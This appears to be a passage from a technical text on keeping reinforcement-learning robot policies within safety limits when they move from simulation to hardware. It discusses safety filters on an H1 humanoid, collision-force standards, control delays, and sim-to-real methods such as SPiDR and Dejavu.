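The command satisfied the constraint exactly, and the arm satisfied it approximately. The difference of less than a millimetre hardly matters with a 50 mm margin, and the robot never operated the wrong switch. But both distances refer to a model of the switches built from the robot's head camera. If the camera placed a switch 5 mm from its true position, both distances would be wrong by up to 5 mm, and the error would not show in either. Checking them would require measuring the gap separately, for example by motion capture.

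Speeds and external forces are harder to obtain than joint angles, because the controller usually has to estimate them from noisy signals. Smoothing removes noise but adds lag. Many estimators respond to a sudden force $F$ as

$$\hat F(t) = F\left(1 - e^{-t/T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the estimator's time constant. If $T$ is 20 ms and a foot strikes the ground for 10 ms, the estimate has reached only 39 per cent of the force when the strike ends. A smaller $T$ would shorten the lag but pass more noise into the motor commands.

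In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) had to accept this compromise on a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 motorised joints and no force sensors. Their safety filter needs the external forces to predict the robot's acceleration, so an estimator infers them from the joint encoders and an inertial sensor. They think the estimator's lag at each footfall probably contributed to the joint-speed violations they recorded.

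### Wrong masses and missing parts

The H1 in their laboratory also differed from the manufacturer's official model file by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its body mass. A mass error did not change the simple cart's final speed, because the motor only had to balance friction. A humanoid's legs, however, carry its weight all the time. Leaving 8 kg out of the model omits about 78 N of load, which acts on different joints as the robot shifts from one leg to the other.

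Muraccioli and colleagues added the known masses to the model and checked how well the robot tracked positions with low motor gains. The corrected model was closer to the real robot but still imperfect. They used it both to train the walking policy and to run the filter, so the two shared any remaining error.

A missing part can also undermine a constraint, though less obviously. Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, trained two UR5e robot arms in simulation to lift an object together by its handles. To prevent crushing or tearing, they ended any episode in which the distance between the grippers changed by more than 2 cm. In the simulator, this kept the force on the grippers below 30 N.

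The move to physical arms revealed that the simulator's gripper model left out the coupler, a small connecting part. The same joint angles put the real fingers in a slightly different place, so a policy that stayed within the 2 cm limit could still squeeze the object too hard. The constraint limited distance as a substitute for force, but the relation between the two held only for the simulated gripper.

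The researchers tightened the limit to 1.5 cm and 1 cm and continued training for 200,000 steps. The physical arms then lifted the object in about 24 seconds without visible squeezing or tearing. This is reasonable evidence that the fix worked for that object, but the published hardware results are photographs and height curves, which do not establish that the force stayed below 30 N.

### How far a model error weakens a speed limit

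For a speed limit, a short calculation relates the size of a model error to the size of the violation. Let $v$ be a joint's speed and $h = v_{\max} - v$ its remaining margin. The filter allows a commanded acceleration of at most $\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets how abruptly it intervenes. Suppose the real acceleration differs from the command by at most $\delta$, whether from a wrong mass, a weak motor or an unmodelled force. The real margin then satisfies

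$$\dot h \ge -\lambda h - \delta,$$

and solving this from a starting margin $h(0)$ gives the bound that Muraccioli and colleagues use:

$$h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\lambda t} - \frac{\delta}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right).$$

The first term shrinks toward zero, so in the worst case the margin approaches $-\delta/\lambda$, where the joint exceeds its speed limit by $\delta/\lambda$. The filter then commands a deceleration of $\lambda \times \delta/\lambda = \delta$, just enough to cancel the error. With $\delta = 2$ rad/s² and $\lambda = 10$ per second, the joint may exceed its limit by 0.2 rad/s, which is 10% of a 2 rad/s limit.

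The same formula applies to the cart with too little friction. Its filter used $\lambda = 2$ and assumed a friction force of $2v$ newtons, but the true force was $v$ newtons. At the final speed of 1.05 m/s, the acceleration error was about 0.105 m/s². Dividing this by $\lambda$ gives an excess speed of about 0.05 m/s, as before.

The excess over a position limit has a similar bound, but it shrinks with the square of $\lambda$. With the tuning that returns the joint to its limit fastest without oscillation, the excess is at most $4\delta/\lambda^2$. For the same numbers, this bound is 0.08 rad, or about 4.6 degrees.

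Both formulas suggest making $\lambda$ larger. Delay prevents this. If the policy always pushes as hard as the filter allows, and each command acts $\tau$ seconds late, the margin follows

$$\dot h(t) = -\lambda\, h(t-\tau).$$

A solution of the form $h = e^{-st}$ requires $s e^{-s\tau} = \lambda$, and the left-hand side is at most $1/(e\tau)$. The margin can therefore settle without crossing zero only if $\lambda\tau \le 1/e \approx 0.37$. With $\lambda = 10$, the longest delay that avoids overshoot is 37 ms, though the overshoot at 40 ms is still negligible. At the Mini Pupper's delay of 76 ms, a joint that starts from rest would exceed its speed limit by about 26 per cent, even with a perfect model and unlimited torque.

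The designer must therefore balance two errors, which requires values for both $\delta$ and $\tau$. The theorem assumes $\delta$ is known. In a simulation where the filter's model matches the simulated robot, $\delta$ is close to zero and the bound allows almost no violation, however large the violations on hardware are.

### A safety filter on an arm and a humanoid

In experiments by Muraccioli and colleagues, a filter takes the motor torques that the learned policy outputs at every control step and searches for joint accelerations that satisfy the limits on joint position, joint speed, motor torque and the distance between parts of the body, all at once. One version of the filter chooses the permitted accelerations that change the policy's torques least, while the other chooses those closest to the accelerations the policy's torques would have caused. The second version relies more heavily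 on the robot model because it has to calculate what those accelerations would have been.

The first test of the filter used a Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints, running a public policy trained without safety constraints. Under normal conditions the arm moved between two targets 200 mm apart, and the filter changed its path by no more than the policy's own variation between repetitions. The arm then started from a posture that was not in the policy's training. The unfiltered policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered the arm's protective shutdown, while both versions of the filter kept the joint within its range.

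The H1 was a harder test. Its walking policy already came from a safe training method, which ends episodes at random when the robot violates a constraint. The training constraints covered joint positions, torques and collisions between the ankles, and the filter kept these and added others, including a limit on joint speed. Muraccioli and colleagues ran the policy alone and with each version of the filter, on the robot and in simulation, and counted violations per second across all joints. The simulated rate is in brackets.

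| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, least torque change | Filter, least acceleration change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Joint speed | 1.05 (0.00) | 0.80 (0.00) | 1.32 (0.00) |
| Self-collision | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Motor torque | 8.97 (3.14) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Total | 10.04 (3.14) | 0.80 (0.00) | 1.32 (0.00) |

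In simulation, both versions of the filter removed every violation. On the robot, some violations remained, all involving joint speed.

The best total, 0.80 per second, is 92 per cent lower than the unfiltered policy's 10.04, but about 97 per cent of that improvement comes from the torque limit. The filter can cap a torque command directly, whereas it can limit speed only by predicting accelerations from an imperfect model. For joint speed, one version of the filter reduced the rate by about a quarter, and the other had a higher rate than the unfiltered policy. The joint-speed row is therefore more useful than the total for judging the risk from fast-moving legs.

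Each hardware figure comes from about one minute of running. The three speed rates correspond to roughly 63, 48 and 79 violations, but these probably cluster at hard footfalls, and one bad step could produce several. The order of the three rates could therefore change if the one-minute runs were repeated. The finding that some speed violations still occur with the filter is much better supported, since both versions showed dozens of them.

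A second measurement supports the view that model error caused the difference. The version designed to preserve acceleration did so 14.3 per cent better than the other in simulation, but only 0.9 per cent better on the robot, where the model it relied on was inaccurate.

Muraccioli and colleagues ran the humanoid's statistical tests in simulation, with 200 paired trials per controller, citing the risk to the hardware as one reason. In one set, they commanded high walking speeds and ended each trial when the robot fell or broke a limit. The policy alone lasted a median of 2.59 seconds, and the two versions of the filter lasted 2.96 and 3.10 seconds. Part of this gain comes from the rule for ending trials, because the unfiltered policy survived about as long as the filtered ones when violations did not count. On uneven ground, the median was 10 to 11 seconds for every controller. These trials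 are good evidence that the filter does not make the simulated robot fall sooner. They cannot settle the question about joint speed from the hardware tests, because the rate of joint-speed violations was already zero in simulation.

### Contact and impact

A footfall or a collision changes forces within milliseconds, which is difficult for every part of the control chain to handle. If an impact adds an unmodelled acceleration of 100 rad/s² for 5 ms and the filter has $\lambda = 10$, the long-run bound $\delta/\lambda$ allows an excess of 10 rad/s, which is too loose to be useful. The full formula gives $10\,(1-e^{-0.05})$, or about 0.49 rad/s. The filter removes very little of this excess in 5 ms, so the size of the violation depends almost entirely on the impact.

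Simulators reproduce some impacts well. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with recordings of a cube tossed onto a table. With contact parameters fitted to the data, the simulators captured impacts without a bounce surprisingly well, but generally failed to reproduce bounces. They also captured the overall motion of Cassie, a two-legged robot, landing from a jump, though differences between the modelled and the real robot limited their accuracy. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) found that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality. A simulated foot strike may therefore be accurate enough to develop a walking policy but not to verify a limit on peak force.

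Peak force matters most when the robot hits a person. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives a simple way to estimate it. The calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them, and assumes that all the energy of their relative motion goes into the spring:

$$\tfrac12 \mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}\right)^{-1}.$$

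For a hand, the specification gives a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. With these values, a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg moving at 0.4 m/s would hit the hand with a force of about 80 N.

Measurements often disagree with this calculation. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how engineers interpret the specification of that name, compared the calculated forces with those measured when a KUKA iiwa arm pressed against a fixed device. In one position the measured force was more than 100 N higher than the estimate, even with the best available value for the arm's mass. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) measured two arms and found that the force could vary by more than 100 per cent within the space each could reach. Collisions tended to be harder close to the robot's base and low down. Because the formula was too low in some places and too high in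 others, a constant safety factor large enough to protect people everywhere would make the robot slower than necessary in parts of the workspace.

Collision forces also vary with tools, padding and settings. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports 2,250 collisions with three robots at various speeds and in different directions, with different stop settings and with soft covers. It concludes that measurements on the actual installation are indispensable.

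The current standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, takes the same position. Its Part 2 absorbed most of the formerly separate ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that clause 6.3.3 now requires engineers to measure forces and pressures during contact, which the 2011 edition did not. Annex M gives the limits for 29 regions of the body, and Annex N describes how to measure. Both annexes are formally informative, not binding, although the main text refers to the limits. The limits distinguish between a clamped body part, which cannot escape, and a brief blow from which it can recoil. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) sets out test methods and the properties that the measuring device needs.

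The standard applies these requirements to a complete installation. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, states that only an application can be validated as collaborative, and it avoids the term "collaborative robot". This fits the measurements, because the same arm can be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a screwdriver. The standard does not cover service robots that the public can approach.

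An average force below a limit does not show that every impact stayed below it. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 real impacts at 0.4 m/s, recorded with a certified device, against a limit of 140 N for clamping contact. The mean force was 98 N, with a standard deviation of 44 N. One standard deviation above the mean is 142 N, so individual impacts may have exceeded the limit, but these figures don't show how many. The largest force or the number of impacts above 140 N would show whether the limit held in all 60.

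Engineers currently choose the measurement points by experience. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that a simulator could identify where the forces are likely to be highest, which would reduce the number of physical tests. They regard replacing the measurements altogether as a theoretical, long-term possibility. Using simulation to choose the right points would already be useful, because the force can double within one arm's workspace.

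### Missed computation deadlines

A filter also has to finish its calculation before the motors need the next command. The cart's guarantee failed when commands came too far apart, and *Physical AI* points out that such guarantees do not automatically cover late commands either. This problem usually doesn't appear in simulation, because simulated time can pause until the calculation is done.

Muraccioli and colleagues' filter took about 0.35 ms per cycle on average, out of 2.5 ms available. Communication was the limiting factor, because the H1's own software interface started to add delays above 400 commands per second. Liu and colleagues' solver took about 0.5 ms on average, and never more than 2.5 ms, in a 20 ms period. Reporting only the solver's time would have hidden the overruns in their whole control loop, which exceeded 20 ms in 417 samples with the robot standing in one place and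 44 with it standing in another. The longest cycle took 36.8 ms.

The effect of a late command depends on the controller beneath the filter. The G1's arm receives target positions, so if a command is late, the arm keeps moving toward the last target the filter approved. A cart that receives forces keeps accelerating. For the same number of late commands, the cart is more likely to break its limit.

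Sometimes the filter finds no acceptable command. In one of Liu and colleagues' rounds, the arm moved past the edge of the modelled switch and the filter's geometry check rejected its position. The arm then stayed still for 61 seconds, until the operator intervened, because the software had no time limit for holding still. Freezing is safe for an arm beside a switch, but a humanoid that froze in mid-step would fall. On the uneven ground in Muraccioli and colleagues' simulation, one version of the filter could not satisfy all its constraints at once in about 5 per cent of cases, and the other in 11 per cent. They tried both damping the joints and handing control back to the unfiltered policy, and found no significant difference in how long the robot stayed up.

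Control rates can also differ by design between training and hardware. Luo and colleagues trained their policy at four commands per second because a higher rate made learning unstable, but the physical arms needed 20. They spread each command over five cycles with smooth transitions, and the software discarded any command that differed too sharply from the previous one.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran a hardware-in-the-loop test of a trained driving policy in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The policy ran on the type of computer that controls a real autonomous vehicle, while a second computer simulated a road junction with traffic, sent observations to the controller and received steering and acceleration commands. They had to convert the neural network to a format that the vehicle's computer could run, so the test also checked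 that the converted policy still behaved safely. The safety condition continued to hold when they added noise to the observations, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 m in the positions of other vehicles.

Such a test can catch missed deadlines only if the simulated traffic keeps moving while the controller computes. If the simulation pauses for each reply, a controller that takes half a second looks as safe as one that takes a millisecond. A timing test should also run the camera processing and logging that the finished robot will run, and report the longest cycle as well as the average. Liu and colleagues' cycles averaged about 9 ms, but one took 36.8 ms.

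### Adding the effects to the simulator

A simulator can include all of these effects, and modeling a delay, an extra 8 kg or a missing coupler takes little effort. The robot is still needed because in each of these cases somebody first had to notice the effect on hardware and measure it.

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) fitted a detailed motor and friction model to recordings of one servo on a pendulum test bench, then used the model for all 16 motors of a simulated robot hand. It then played the same movement on the real and simulated hands and estimated the delays of the joint sensors, the commands and the camera from the time shifts that best aligned the two. With these corrections, the simulated joint positions followed the real ones closely.

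A motor model can sometimes be fitted without a test bench. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) describes a method that fits the model to the robot's ordinary movements, using only commanded positions and measured joint motion. On movements not used for fitting, the resulting model had an average position error of 7.54 milliradians, compared with 14.20 for a model from a test bench.

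Simulators tend to explain less of how more complex robots move. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) reports fitting 60 parameters to a Booster K1 humanoid, including friction for 22 joints. On new movements, the best of three methods reduced the prediction error measure by only 14.4 per cent. In *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025), adding measured friction and delay to the simulation brought its motion much closer to the real motion, but significant torque errors remained. The paper attributes them to effects such as play in the gears and to the torque measurement, which drifts with motor temperature. A simulator fitted to a cold robot may therefore be wrong once the motors have warmed up.

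Another approach is to skip the measurement and vary everything in the simulator over wide ranges, as many training methods do to prepare a policy for the real robot. This only covers errors in quantities that someone thought to vary. Luo and colleagues, for example, could not have varied the length of a coupler that their model did not contain. Very wide ranges also make a filter more cautious than some robots need, since a filter that must tolerate any delay from 5 to 76 ms has to intervene gently and early even on robots with short delays.

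Once physical effects have been measured on hardware, simulation can test them far more extensively than the laboratory can. Muraccioli and colleagues' two filters both had zero violations in simulation because the simulated humanoid behaved almost exactly as the filter's model predicted. Simulating an H1 that weighs 8 kg more than the filter's model, with a force estimate that lags at each footfall, might well show a difference between them, and the simulated robot could walk for hours instead of one minute. If the version that preserves acceleration again had more speed violations, the difference seen on the physical robot would look much less like chance.

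## Keeping a constraint satisfied when a policy moves from simulation to a robot

On the H1 humanoid, safety filters that removed every violation in simulation still let through about one joint-speed violation per second on the physical robot. A policy without a filter has even less protection. It learned to satisfy a constraint on simulated robots and must now satisfy it on a machine it has never controlled. Running it there without further training is called zero-shot transfer.

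The standard way to prepare a policy for a real robot is domain randomisation, which means training it on many simulated versions of the robot with varied masses, friction, delays and other parameters, so that it cannot depend on any one value being exact. This has worked well for tasks such as walking. Safety constraints need more care because the usual method controls only the average cost over all the simulated robots, so the policy may still exceed the limit on the one real robot it runs on.

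### An average can hide an unsafe robot

Let $\xi$ stand for one randomly drawn set of simulated parameters, and let $J_\xi(\pi)$ and $C_\xi(\pi)$ be the expected reward and expected cost of policy $\pi$ on that simulated robot. Domain randomisation turns the CMDP into

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \le d .$$

Suppose a four-legged robot may violate its safety constraint on at most 25 steps per episode on average. In simulation, half of the floors are grippy and half are slippery. The trained policy violates the constraint on 5 steps per episode on grippy floors and 40 on slippery ones, so it meets the limit with an average of 22.5. If the laboratory floor is slippery, the real robot violates the constraint on 40 steps per episode, 60 per cent over the limit.

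Running more simulations would not help, because 22.5 is already the correct average. Even larger violations may barely affect the average if they occur only in rare conditions. If one simulated floor in ten is slippery and the policy breaks the limit only there, it can have 250 violating steps on the slippery floor and still average 25.

A stricter designer could require every simulated robot to stay within budget. That would solve the problem with the floors but protect only robots that resemble one of the simulated ones. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which every simulated model is nearly right and the policy is still unsafe. A robot makes one choice at the start, then stays permanently in one of two states. The "busy" state produces one unit of reward and one unit of cost per step, and the "idle" state produces neither. With an error of 0.01, the chances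 of ending up in the busy state are as follows.

| Choice | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Second action | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to enter the busy state has a total discounted cost of 99. Let the budget be $0.51 \times 99 = 50.49$. In simulation the first action just meets the budget and earns more reward than the second, so training selects it. In reality its discounted cost is $0.52 \times 99 = 51.48$, which breaks the constraint. The second action would have been safe, but nothing in the simulators would lead training to select it.

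Randomising more widely in training may not be enough to keep a constraint satisfied. As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter for a simulated race car from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but policies trained with plain domain randomisation still broke the constraint in a second, more realistic simulator. One likely reason is that the second simulator included forces between the tyres and the ground, which the training simulator left out at every throttle setting. Wide ranges can also introduce scenarios that no policy could solve, which makes training noisier and the final policy worse, according to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026).

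### A bound on the real cost

The race car and the busy robot both fail because the simulated cost is lower than the real cost. As and colleagues proved a limit on the size of that difference:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] \;+\; \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_\xi(s,a)\big].$$

Here $D_\xi(s,a)$ is the one-step model error, the distance between the simulator's next state and the real robot's next state after action $a$ in state $s$. If both are deterministic, this is the distance between two states. Otherwise, it is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The second expectation averages this error over the simulated robots and over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. The constant $L$ is the most that the real robot's expected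 future cost can change when its state shifts by one unit.

The proof compares the simulator with reality one step at a time. In each step, the model error moves the robot by $D_\xi$ on average, which changes its expected future cost by at most $L D_\xi$. This error can occur at every step, and the steps' discounted weights add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

For $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$ and an average error of 0.001, the extra cost is at most

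$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.01} \times 0.001 = 0.099 .$$

A budget of 25 violating steps, spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, has a discounted total of about 2.5. The possible extra cost is about 4 per cent of that, so a designer could cover it by training with a budget of 2.4.

The result depends heavily on $L$. With $L = 100$ and the same model error, the extra cost could reach 9.9, about four times the budget. $L$ is 100 in the example with two final states, because the states are one unit apart and a robot will incur a discounted cost of 100 in the busy state and none in the idle state. The model error of 0.01 in that example occurs only in the first step, which carries 1 per cent of the discounted weight, so the average error is 0.0001. The bound on the extra cost is then $9{,}900 \times 0.0001 = 0.99$. This is exactly the difference between 51.48 and 50.49, so no smaller bound of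 this form could be correct for every robot.

Robots come close to this situation whenever a small difference leads to a very different outcome. For example, $L$ is large when landing a foot a centimetre further out may save a walking robot from a fall.

### Replacing the unknown error with disagreement

Neither $L$ nor the model error can come from simulation alone. The error is a comparison with the real robot, and $L$ describes how the real robot's future cost depends on its state. As and colleagues therefore replace both with something a simulator can calculate. Their method, SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), works as follows:

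1. The policy acts on one simulated robot, as in ordinary domain randomisation.
2. At each step, $n$ other simulated robots, with different parameters, start from the same state and take the same action.
3. The software calculates the variance of their next states, adding up the variances of all the components of the state. Call this total the disagreement, $\sigma^2(s,a)$.
4. It adds a multiple of the disagreement to the cost, so that training uses $\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + w\,\sigma^2(s,a)$.
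5. Any algorithm for CMDPs then trains the policy to keep the average of this higher cost within the original budget.

The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree, even if none of them predicts a violation there.

Suppose half the simulated 10 kg carts have a friction force of $v$ newtons at speed $v$, and the other half have $3v$. At 50 commands per second, the two groups' predicted next speeds differ by 0.004 m/s when the cart moves at 1 m/s, and by 0.0004 m/s when it moves at 0.1 m/s. The variance, and therefore the penalty, is a hundred times larger at the higher speed. The penalty makes the policy drive more slowly, which is sensible for a cart with uncertain friction and a speed limit.

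The method can miss an error that all the simulators share. In the cart example, suppose every simulated cart weighs 10 kg and the real one weighs 8 kg. When the cart starts from rest, friction is zero and all the simulators predict the same acceleration, so there is no penalty, but the real cart accelerates 25 per cent faster than predicted. A part missing from every simulator, such as Luo and colleagues' gripper coupler, also adds no penalty.

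The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the real robot behaves much like the mixture of simulated ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, quantifies this similarity. It is infinite if the robot can do something that every simulator rules out. The proof also assumes that the states stay within a bounded region and that the simulators' predictions never agree too closely. Under these conditions, a large enough weight $w$ makes the penalty at least as large as the possible error, with high probability, so a policy that meets the penalised budget in simulation also meets the real one. Using more simulated robots makes the estimate of the disagreement more accurate, but does not remove the error that comes from all the simulators differing from reality.

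The theorem also assumes that $L$ is finite. If the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses a line, the expected future cost generally jumps there too, and no finite $L$ can bound that jump. The joint-limit cost in As and colleagues' walking experiment jumps in this way. The theorem therefore explains why the penalty should help on that robot, but does not prove that the robot is safe.

To choose $w$, As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost itself. They then test on the real robot and lower $w$ step by step until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the first value is high enough, the first policy on the robot is already safe and the later tests only improve its performance. But deciding what is high enough requires judging the simulator's accuracy. Choosing $w$ this way also makes the final policy depend on robot trials,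 even though all its training took place in simulation.

### SPiDR in simulation and on two robots

As and colleagues first ran sim-to-sim tests on six tasks, with five training seeds for each. Four tasks came from the suite of real-world difficulties by Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, one was a navigation task from Safety Gym, and one was the race car. Each test simulator differed from the training simulators in some way that training had not covered. For example, the simulated quadruped trained with fixed friction and body density, and both varied in the test.

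SPiDR met the constraint on all six tasks, while plain domain randomisation and training on a single simulated model both failed on all six. The tests included errors in parameters that the training simulators shared, so the penalty evidently gave some protection against errors it could not measure directly. A plausible explanation is that a policy that avoids uncertain states also moves more gently, which leaves a margin for other errors. The theorem does not guarantee this protection, which might fail against a different shared error.

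Because the "real" robot in these tests was a second simulator, the researchers could also measure its cost and check the penalty directly. On all six tasks, the average penalty roughly matched or exceeded the difference between training cost and test cost. On three tasks, they varied the number of simulated robots used to measure disagreement. Using eight or more kept the cost within budget, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

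The first hardware test used a small remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. Touching an obstacle incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes were penalized more. A motion-capture system measured the car's position. The second test used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 whenever any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide. One reason As and colleagues chose this constraint is that joint encoders measure it reliably, which avoids the estimation lag that complicated the joint-speed results on the H1.

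Each policy ran five times on the car and ten times on the Go1, with the same sequences of commands for every Go1 policy. On both robots, plain domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but went far over it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. The Go1 result was the same when PPO replaced the original learning algorithm. Five or ten trials cannot establish a low violation rate, but they can reveal a large difference between two methods, and here a large difference favoured SPiDR on two very different robots.

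Caution reduced performance only slightly in these tests. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when they moved from simulation to reality. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than plain domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the goal.

A third method, RAMU, did much worse on the Go1. It trains on a single simulated robot and calculates pessimistic cost and reward estimates instead of simulating variants of the robot. RAMU followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all its trials without a fall. RAMU's figure would be six trials out of 50 if it comes from five trained policies with ten trials each.

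This comparison is weaker evidence about the two kinds of pessimism than it first appears. As and colleagues ran RAMU with its default settings and without domain randomisation, and they think this is mainly why it failed. The constraint was also not about falling. A robot that cannot walk outside its simulator has a general transfer problem, which RAMU might solve if it also trained on varied robots. As and colleagues say the two approaches could be combined but did not test this. In the simulated tasks from the real-world suite, which did not require transfer to hardware, RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well.

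The simplest alternative to adding a penalty is to train with a smaller budget and keep the difference as a safety margin. As and colleagues tried this on the real car with training budgets of 7.5 and zero. Both lowered the real cost, but neither brought it within the limit. With a budget of zero, the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation, much as the constrained methods in GUARD had difficulty with a target of zero. A smaller budget also applies the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR applies it where the simulators' predictions differ. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole, the predictions differed most near the upright position, where a small push decides which way the pole falls.

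SPiDR's penalty can become too cautious when the simulated robots vary widely. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) makes this criticism and points out that As and colleagues used narrow parameter ranges on the Safety Gym task. Those ranges were indeed narrow, and covered only the strength of the two actuators. An engineer who knows little about a robot would need wide ranges, which produce large disagreements between the simulations almost everywhere. A policy that has to avoid all of these disagreements may be unable to do anything useful.

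### Three other guarantees

SPiDR's guarantee depends on the simulators being close to the robot. Three other approaches rely on different information. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses data from a policy that is already running safely. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) uses knowledge of how well a low-level controller follows its commands. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses a large sample of the places where the robot will work.

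| Method | What it guarantees | Real data it needs | What hardware has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPiDR | Expected cost within budget | None in the theorem, but robot trials to set the penalty weight | Resulting cost on two robots |
| Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess's method) | A small chance that any policy ever deployed exceeds its expected-cost limit | Many runs of a policy that is already safe | Nothing |
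| Cascade guarantee | A minimum chance of a whole run without a violation | None for training, but the low-level controller's tracking accuracy must be known | Nothing |
| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | A minimum average safety rate in new rooms | Hundreds of representative rooms | Resulting collision rate in ten rooms |

#### Testing each new policy before it runs

Tangri and Calliess consider a company that already has a safe policy on its robots and wants to replace it with a better one from simulation. Their method, Dejavu, uses recordings of the old policy to estimate the new policy's real cost before the new policy runs on a robot. Suppose the old policy passes an obstacle fast in 20 per cent of runs, and the new one would do so in 40 per cent. Each recorded fast run then gets a weight of 2, and each slow run gets a weight of 0.75. If a fast run has a cost of 1 and a slow run has a cost of 0,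 100 recordings with 20 fast runs give an estimate of $20 \times 2 / 100 = 0.4$, which is the new policy's expected cost.

This only works if the old policy is random enough to sometimes take every action the new one might take. The two policies must also be very similar, because the weights multiply over time. If the new policy is just 1 per cent more likely to take each recorded action, the weight after 1,000 steps is about 21,000, and a few recordings dominate the estimate. Dejavu limits the weights to a preset maximum, and its guarantee assumes that they never reach it. If they do, the estimated cost is too low, and an unsafe policy can appear to satisfy the constraint. Training therefore penalises the new policy for differing from the old one, so the policy improves in small steps.

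Dejavu approves a policy once an upper confidence limit on its cost falls below the allowed cost. Tangri and Calliess use a limit that remains valid however often they check it, because someone who checks an ordinary limit after every batch of data will eventually see a favourable result by luck.

Repeated updates create a similar problem, because a 5 per cent risk of wrongly approving each policy adds up to 100 per cent after 20 tests. Dejavu divides a fixed total risk among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the total. When a policy passes its test, the full method also passes that test's share on to later tests, so that they do not become impossibly strict. In the experiments, the total was 7.5 per cent, plus 2.5 per cent for the chance that the first policy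 was unsafe. The probability that any deployed policy would ever exceed its expected-cost limit was therefore at most 10 per cent.

This guarantee holds even when the simulator is inaccurate, but an inaccurate simulator produces worse candidates, which need more data to pass or never pass. Dejavu was tested on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each and deliberately optimistic training simulators. It kept its guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR also stayed safe without training on any data from the simulated "real" system, although Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty for each task.

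The main obstacle to using Dejavu on a robot is the amount of data it needs. On two of the tasks it was allowed 10 million steps of data from the system in operation, which at 50 commands per second would be about 56 hours of continuous movement. A warehouse fleet could record that in a day, but a laboratory with one humanoid would find it hard. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's dynamics never change, so the "lifetime" it covers can include any number of software updates, but not worn motors or a new floor.

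#### Drones and their inner control loops

Rabiei and colleagues study systems in which one part drives another without being affected in return. A drone's tilt determines how it accelerates sideways, for example, but its position has no effect on its tilt. They train the policy on a simplified drone that takes up any commanded tilt at once. On the full drone, a low-level controller follows the commanded tilt with some error, and their theorem limits the harm this can do:

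$$P(\text{no violation}) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta - \frac{\kappa\,(e_0 + \beta\,\Theta)}{1-q}.$$

The simplified drone violates the constraint with probability at most $\delta$. The tilt error starts at $e_0$, a fraction $q$ of it remains after each step, and each radian of change in the command adds at most $\beta$ radians of error. $\Theta$ is the total expected change in the command over the flight, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the probabilities of the drone's next position and speed.

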